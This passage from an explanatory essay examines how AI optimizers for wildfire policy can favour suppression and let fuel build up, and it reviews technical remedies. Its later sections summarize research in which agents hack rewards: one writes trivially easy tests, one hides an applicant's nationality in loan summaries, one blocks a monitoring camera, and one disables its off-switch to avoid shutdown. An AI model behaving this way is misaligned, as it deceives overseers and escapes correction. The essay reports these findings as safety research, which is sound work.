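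Other gaps in the records are also documented. Thompson and colleagues point out that most land hasn't burned in the past fifty years, and that the history can't show how much a change in fire or fuel management would reduce risk. Miller found no reliable maps of where crews had taken which actions, which makes it hard to tell what their work achieved. The full loop, in which a model recommends suppression, crews follow the advice, and the next round of training data contains even fewer unfought fires, is still an inference. The full-suppression orders of 2026 also reduce the data on unfought fires, without any AI. A policy simulator can avoid part of the problem by computing the outcome of every fire with and without suppression, as the Oregon simulator does, provided its fire model is accurate for the fires that crews normally put out.

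Performance measures could add a second feedback loop. Colorado's goal for the new aircraft was to keep every fire that threatens something of value under 100 acres, and to keep fires near homes under ten acres 98% of the time. California's fire agency, Cal Fire, aims to hold 95% of fires to ten acres or less. Since 2023 it has also used AI to look for smoke in images from a network of mountaintop cameras, and officials have cited the fires the system found before anyone called 911 as evidence of its success. That is a sensible measure for a system that detects smoke but doesn't decide how anyone responds.

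An early-containment target would be a poor test for software that recommends which fires to fight, because every fire the software advised leaving alone would count as a failure once it passed ten acres. Early containment also reveals little about the slow variable. Calkin and colleagues report that the success rate of initial attack held steady while the area burned by large fires rose for decades. The targets and what they miss are documented, but it is an inference that anyone will train or select a dispatch system to meet them, although the firefighting agents described earlier are already rewarded mainly for keeping burned area down.

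Letting a fire burn for weeks also takes people who know how to do it. Chaney and colleagues report that Representative Andrea Salinas told Schultz at the July 2026 hearing that the Forest Service had lost 16% of its workforce since 2024. AI didn't cause that loss, but if software recommended suppression nearly every time, new managers would get little practice at anything else. An agency that later changed the software might then have few people able to carry out its advice. This is also an inference, and experience doesn't guarantee that managers will let fires burn. The Gila and Selway-Bitterroot wildernesses are both known for managing natural fire, yet Miller judged that managers in 2007 missed 27% of the opportunities in the Gila area and less than 5% in the Selway-Bitterroot.

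### Why retraining the software is not enough

Software is easier to change than an agency. Developers can rewrite a reward function and retrain a small model within days, whereas the Forest Service kept the 10 a.m. rule for more than forty years. Officials may also resist change to protect their careers or avoid lawsuits, motives that a model lacks. If someone noticed the same mistake in an AI system and an agency, developers could correct the system much sooner than officials could change the agency's policy.

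But retraining changes only the policy, while the fuel, the houses and the shortage of experienced staff remain. Donovan and Brown cite a 2002 estimate that about 74 million acres of national forest needed treatment. Wildfires have since burned some of that land, so the figure is dated. At the rate Schultz reported for 2025, 3.3 million acres a year, treating it all once would take about 22 years. By then, much of the fuel in dry pine forest would have grown back on the acres treated first.

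The timing of the correction therefore matters more than the speed of retraining. In the worked example, if the system is corrected in year 5, letting a fire burn has an extra cost of 2.5, and at a 4% discount rate the system will start letting fires burn. If the correction comes in year 50, the extra cost is 7, and the system will keep suppressing fires even though its reward now counts every later loss.

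## Which remedies work, and what each one costs

Fixing one flaw in an objective usually leaves the others in place. Simulating more years doesn't help if the reward omits fuel, and a complete reward doesn't help if no simulated future contains an extreme fire.

| Failure | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon ends before the loss arrives | Simulate more years, or put a value on the forest left at the end | Computing time, or a forecast of what happens after the run |
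| The reward omits a loss | Limit fuel directly, or score policies for several groups | Someone must choose the limit or settle conflicts between groups |
| The sample contains no extreme fire | Simulate extreme years more often, or optimize the worst outcomes | An estimate of how often extremes occur, and sometimes a worse average |
| The optimizer exploits a flawed proxy | Stay close to a trusted policy, penalize side effects, or rely on a person's foresight | The faults of that policy, baseline or person |

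### A value for the forest at the end

A longer run is the obvious remedy for a short horizon, but doubling its length would roughly double the computing time, which is already long on the full Oregon simulator. The extra years may also add little once the fuel has recovered, as it had after about 25 years at the Oregon site.

Assigning a value to the final landscape can make up for some of the years that a short run leaves out. Modelers can sample landscapes from the last simulated year, simulate each one for several more decades, and fit a formula that predicts later losses from the fuel and vegetation. The optimizer then subtracts the predicted loss at the end of every short run. In the worked example, a 20-year run with a final penalty of 6.76 gave the right answer at a 4% discount rate. Any penalty above 4.38 would have given the same answer, so the forecast could have been about a third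 too low without changing the decision.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests a similar method on a simulated control task. Its planner adds the rewards over a few steps to an estimate of the long-term value of the state near the end of the plan. Planning five steps ahead worked much better than planning one step ahead, but nine steps eventually did no better than five, so the long-term estimate made a five-step horizon long enough.

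### Limits on fuel, and rewards for several groups

Designers who don't know how heavily to penalize fuel buildup in the reward can limit it instead. They might require that no more than 30% of the landscape be heavy with fuel after the first twenty years. The optimizer then picks the best-scoring policy among those that meet the limit. The limit starts after twenty years because an overgrown forest can't meet it at once.

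The limit also has to lead to burning or thinning, unlike the Oregon test policy that responded to high fuel by suppressing every fire.

If timber losses are as high as the upper estimate for the Oregon site, a strict fuel limit might force managers to accept a large net loss each time they let a fire burn. A limit designed for dry pine would also do damage in chaparral. As Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan point out in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints. None of the fire-policy searches described earlier imposed a fuel limit, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would work.

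Scoring each policy for several constituencies is another way to find omissions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* automates a version of this. It treats the true reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration, and trains a policy to do well under the worst plausible weights. This improved worst-case scores in the traffic and pandemic simulators, but the policies did worse when the researchers scored them on features missing from their training. The method is therefore better suited to disagreements about weights than to omissions. None of the four Oregon constituencies' rewards counted homes destroyed, so no weighting of them would protect homes.

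Someone also has to decide between the groups' interests. In the Oregon searches, the homeowners' best policy conflicted with those of the other three groups. A compromise that protects the worst-off group gives a lot of influence to whichever group is hardest to satisfy.

### Simulating rare fires more often

Thirty ordinary runs miss a 1-in-100 loss 74% of the time. *Importance sampling* makes the rare event common in the simulator, then gives it less weight in the average. Suppose modelers raise the chance of the 1,000-point loss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2. Each simulated loss then counts as

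$$1{,}000 \times \frac{0.01}{0.5} = 20$$

The expected loss is still 10, but the standard error of a 30-run average falls from 18.2 to 1.8. The chance of seeing no loss in any of the 30 runs falls to about one in a billion.

The weights are correct only if modelers know the true probability. If the real chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is 20, but the method will keep estimating 10 however many runs they add. Leaving out the weights is worse, because the estimate rises to 500 and the optimizer would accept up to 500 in other losses to avoid an expected loss of 10. Modelers also need to oversample the weather in which managed fires escape, or they may capture the disasters caused by suppression but miss those caused by burning.

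Optimizing conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst share of outcomes, suits an agency that can't absorb a very large loss. But it can favor suppression even when letting a fire burn costs less on average. Suppose suppressing a fire costs 1 and leaves a 1-in-10 chance of losing another 100, while letting it burn costs 3 and carries a 1-in-500 chance of an escape that costs another 1,000. Letting it burn has an expected cost of 5, compared with 11 for suppression, but its average cost in the worst 1% of outcomes is 203, compared with 101 for suppression.

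| | Suppress | Let it burn |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 11 | 5 |
| Average cost in the worst 1% of outcomes | 101 | 203 |

An optimizer that scores policies only on their worst 1% of runs will suppress the fire, even though this more than doubles the average cost. Training is also slow, because only 10 of every 1,000 runs affect the score. An agency could instead minimize the average cost while capping the CVaR (the average cost of those worst runs), which would at least show how much the extra caution adds to the average cost.

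### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers who expect their reward to be flawed can limit how far optimization changes the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a trusted "base policy". They call a proxy reward "reasonable" if it correlates with the true reward across the situations the base policy encounters. They define *reward hacking* as what occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

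They compare policies by *occupancy*, which is how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Let $G$ be how much a new policy improves on the base policy in true reward, and $\tilde G$ how much it improves in the proxy, both in standard deviations under the base policy. If $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

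The distance $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_1/\mu_0 - 1$ over the situations the new policy visits, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the occupancies of the new and base policies. If the gain in the proxy exceeds the penalty for distance, the true reward must have improved too.

Developers of language models usually limit changes in the model's actions instead. This can fail over many steps because small changes add up. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

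Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in five settings, including three of the simulators Pan and colleagues used. In the glucose test, they swapped the two rewards, so the proxy measures money and the true reward measures health. The table gives true rewards, and higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with occupancy penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
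| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in every setting. It achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulators, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulator, where the proxy leaves out political costs. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by checking the true reward, which a real designer can't do.

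The method doesn't help if the base policy is full suppression. Suppose the base policy lets 2% of fires burn and a new policy would let 20% burn. Based on these shares alone, $\chi^2$ is about 1.65. With a correlation of 0.5, the new policy must beat the old one by 1.1 standard deviations on the proxy before the theorem guarantees any real improvement. If the base policy lets only 1 fire in 1,000 burn, the required margin rises to about 5.5 standard deviations. If it lets none burn, $\chi^2$ is infinite, and the optimizer has to keep suppressing every fire.

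The theorem still holds in that case, because a policy that copies full suppression does no worse than full suppression. By the same definition, a program that recommends putting out every fire isn't reward hacking, however much fuel builds up. A better base policy would be the one used in places like Illilouette Creek Basin, where managers let many lightning fires burn. But those places are remote, so their record is weak evidence about fires near towns.

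Detecting that a policy has moved far from the base policy isn't always easy either. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* found that some policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still reached situations that the base policy never had. The network that estimates the distance had too little training, and more training greatly reduced the problem. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the network flagged no such situations, possibly because it couldn't recognize rare events. Marklund and colleagues note that staying close to a base policy limits the good a system can do as well as the harm.

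### Penalizing side effects

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty that doesn't require designers to list the harms they want to avoid. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. It then penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could still achieve them. For an action $a$ in state $s$, the reward becomes

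$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best long-run score the agent can still achieve on extra goal $i$ after action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, partly so that an agent can't benefit from preventing people from shutting it down.

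Comparing outcomes only one step ahead can miss effects that take several steps to appear. In one test, an agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch immediately looks almost harmless, because an agent that waits one step can still disable it on the next. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the measured change is 1 when it should be 250. They solve this by simulating two futures several steps long, one in which the agent acts and then does nothing and one in which it does nothing throughout, so that the comparison includes the shutdown.

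The full method passed all five small grid tests, but without this simulation it failed the off-switch test. Another variant measured change against how the world would have been if the agent had never acted. That agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in one test, but the agent never finished its task when $\lambda$ was above 1.

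In a wildfire, doing nothing means letting the fire burn. Suppose the extra goals are timber and open-forest habitat, with best attainable scores of 90 and 50 after suppression, and 60 and 80 after burning. Each score changes by 30, for a total change of 60, and the scores sum to 140 under either action, so the penalty is $60\lambda/140 \approx 0.43\lambda$. It applies to whichever action is not the baseline, so it doesn't measure which action is better for the forest.

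Designers can use either inaction or another action as the baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the same penalty relative to a designated baseline action, which need not be inaction. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes harm relative to a reference action that designers fix in advance or take from an existing policy. An agency under a full-suppression order would probably choose suppression as the baseline, and the penalty would then discourage any departure from it. But inaction is a dangerous baseline when a fire is burning above a town, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes the general point that inaction isn't always safe.

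Delayed effects are also harder to capture in a forest. Turner and colleagues simulated nine steps, while ladder fuels take decades to grow. The long-run scores could include that growth only if the model used to compute them does. If the simulation assumes that nobody fights later fires, the next fire may clear the fuel that one suppression left behind. Each suppression could then look nearly harmless, even though suppressing fires for a century would cause significant harm.

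Undoing an earlier action was the flaw in the vase test, but it can be desirable in a forest. For example, crews might put out a fire in a dry July and deliberately burn the same ground in October. Schultz and his colleagues propose roughly this as an alternative to letting lightning fires burn.

### The case for planning less far ahead

Looking further ahead can also lead to worse decisions. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish two horizons that people usually treat as one: the evaluation horizon, over which results are judged, and the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the program looks when it chooses a policy. They show that when the program has learned its model from limited data, a shorter planning horizon can produce a better result over a long evaluation horizon.

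Raising the discount factor increases the risk of overfitting. With a discount factor of 0, the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, so errors about what happens next can't mislead it. As the discount factor rises, more policies could be optimal under some model of the world. With 2 actions and 10 states, the number grows from 1 to at least 256 out of a possible 1,024. The planner is then more likely to choose a policy that looks good only because of errors in the data.

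For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, Jiang and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss from planning with discount factor $\gamma$ is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

where $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is the discount factor for evaluation, $n$ is the number of observations of each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The part before the plus sign is the cost of looking too short a way ahead. The rest is the cost of trusting an inaccurate model, and it grows quickly with the planning horizon. Raising the effective horizon from 10 years to 25 takes about 39 times as much data to keep that part from growing, even if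 the number of policies stays the same. This is only an upper limit on the loss, so the real requirement may be much smaller.

They tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, using between 5 and 50 short sequences of data. The evaluation discount factor was 0.99, but the best planning discount factor averaged no more than about 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps. The best planning discount factor rose with more data. The same pattern appeared in a search program that had an accurate model but could simulate only a limited number of futures before each decision.

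More recent work supports this. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner that uses a learned model on four control tasks. Its best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, it scored 8.8% to 85.8% lower on three of the four tasks than at its usual 6 steps, and planning took at least three times as much computation. *POMRL* (2022) finds that better prior knowledge of how the world works lengthens the best horizon, as more data does. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, based on how wrong the model tends to be there.

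This is a serious objection to simply lengthening a fire simulator's horizon. The Oregon study by Houtman and colleagues had 25 years of weather records, and errors in fuel growth can accumulate over a simulated century. But a three-step horizon suits the random problems partly because an action there can lead to any of five states, so its effects probably fade quickly. Fuel, by contrast, persists for decades. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) derives a limit on the loss from short planning that accounts for this difference. The loss is small when actions barely affect which state comes next, or when all states have similar long-run value. Neither condition holds in a dry forest where the decision to fight a fire determines how much fuel remains.

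Lefebvre and Durand also give reasons why a short horizon may work better when the agent can't observe the full state. A program that lacks data on the fuel on the ground has little basis for planning around it. In that case, measuring the fuel may help more than lengthening or shortening the horizon.

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the planning horizon by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data and scoring the resulting policy on the rest. In their tests, this came close to the best fixed horizon for every amount of data. A fire agency could do the same, but a few decades of records are a weak test of a policy for the next century. Knowledge of how fuel grows can make up for some of the missing data.

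### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted overseers

A short horizon can also protect against an agent that games its reward over several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses each action to maximize

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later. The agent gains nothing from setting up a future reward unless the overseer already thinks the step is a good one.

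They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training produced very easy tests and poor programs that passed them. MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
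- **Judging loans.** A model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow was right 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the wording of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively. MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.
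- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a small grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. Agents trained with MONA pushed in one. Even quite inaccurate approval could work if the researchers lengthened the horizon somewhat, though too long a horizon brought the cheating back.

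The cheating returned when the researchers based MONA's approval on the results of a fixed copy of the loan model, because the agent learned to pass nationality to that copy. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, and it can rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct in other ways.

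Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reexamined the box-pushing results. In the original team's released data, a neural-network agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and showed the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a trained model. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low success rate may mostly reflect short training.

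Farquhar and colleagues prove that a short-sighted agent finds the best long-run policy if its overseer correctly values the state that each action leads to, so the overseer's foresight can fully replace the agent's. The overseer's approval plays the same role as the value of the forest at the end of a run, except that the run is only one decision long.

They also prove that, even with an imperfect overseer, the agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how things would go under the expert's policy. Houtman and colleagues' Oregon study closely fits this result, with full suppression as the expert's policy. Houtman and colleagues estimated the effects of letting one fire burn if crews fought every later fire. If their estimates are right, choosing the better option for each fire would do at least as well as full suppression. On their high timber estimate, that means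 letting 23 of the 500 fires burn. Repeating the calculation with the improved policy in place of full suppression could find further gains.

That approval would come from simulated outcomes, which Farquhar and colleagues consider one of the less safe sources. The risk seems small for a program that only chooses whether to fight a fire, because it can do little to manipulate the simulator. The risk would be larger for an agent that writes its own plans and reports.

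Mistaken foresight is the greater danger here. The California foresters who rejected light burning in the 1920s were thinking decades ahead, and they would have approved of every suppression. An agent trained on their approval would have learned full suppression without cheating. Human foresight helps only if people understand the slow variable and can judge each action before its results appear. Fire ecologists now meet that condition better for dry pine forests than for forests where the effects of suppression are still disputed.

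### From the simulator to the forest

An agency can introduce a policy in stages. The software might first make recommendations that nobody follows, then advise on fires in remote areas, and only later on fires near towns. Working in stages should expose programming errors and obviously bad advice, much as comparing simulated fires exposed the errors in the Oregon model. It won't reveal a loss that takes thirty years to develop, and a five-year trial has a 95% chance of missing a 1-in-100-year season.

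Monitoring fuel gives an earlier warning. Crews could survey the ground where they put out fires and return every few years to measure dead wood and young trees. The two Sierra Nevada basins with many managed fires have less surface fuel than similar places without fire, so these surveys can detect the effect of a policy. Field surveys cost money, and a fuel target can also become a flawed proxy if managers meet it by treating the easiest acres. Choosing survey plots at random would make it harder to meet the target that way.

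Unlike measurement, prescribed and managed fire remove fuel, and the evidence for them is much better than for any of the training methods. Wu and colleagues, for example, found lasting protection after mild fires in California's conifer forests. But treating the backlog once would take about two decades at the 2025 rate. Burning also produces smoke, needs trained crews, and occasionally causes a disaster such as the Hermits Peak Fire.

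Review dates should come before a policy becomes too costly to reverse. In the lock-in example, a planner using a 4% discount rate gives up on burning after about 11 years, so a review every five years allows two chances to change course. The reviewers would need the fuel surveys, because burned area might still be falling while fuel builds up. There is little direct evidence on how well such reviews work for fire policy. One difficulty is that an expiry date favors whatever happens by default. For example, the 2018 budget deal's protection for other Forest Service work ends after fiscal year 2027 unless Congress acts. An expiry date on a full-suppression order makes officials justify renewing it, but an expiry date on a managed-fire program brings full suppression back if they do nothing.
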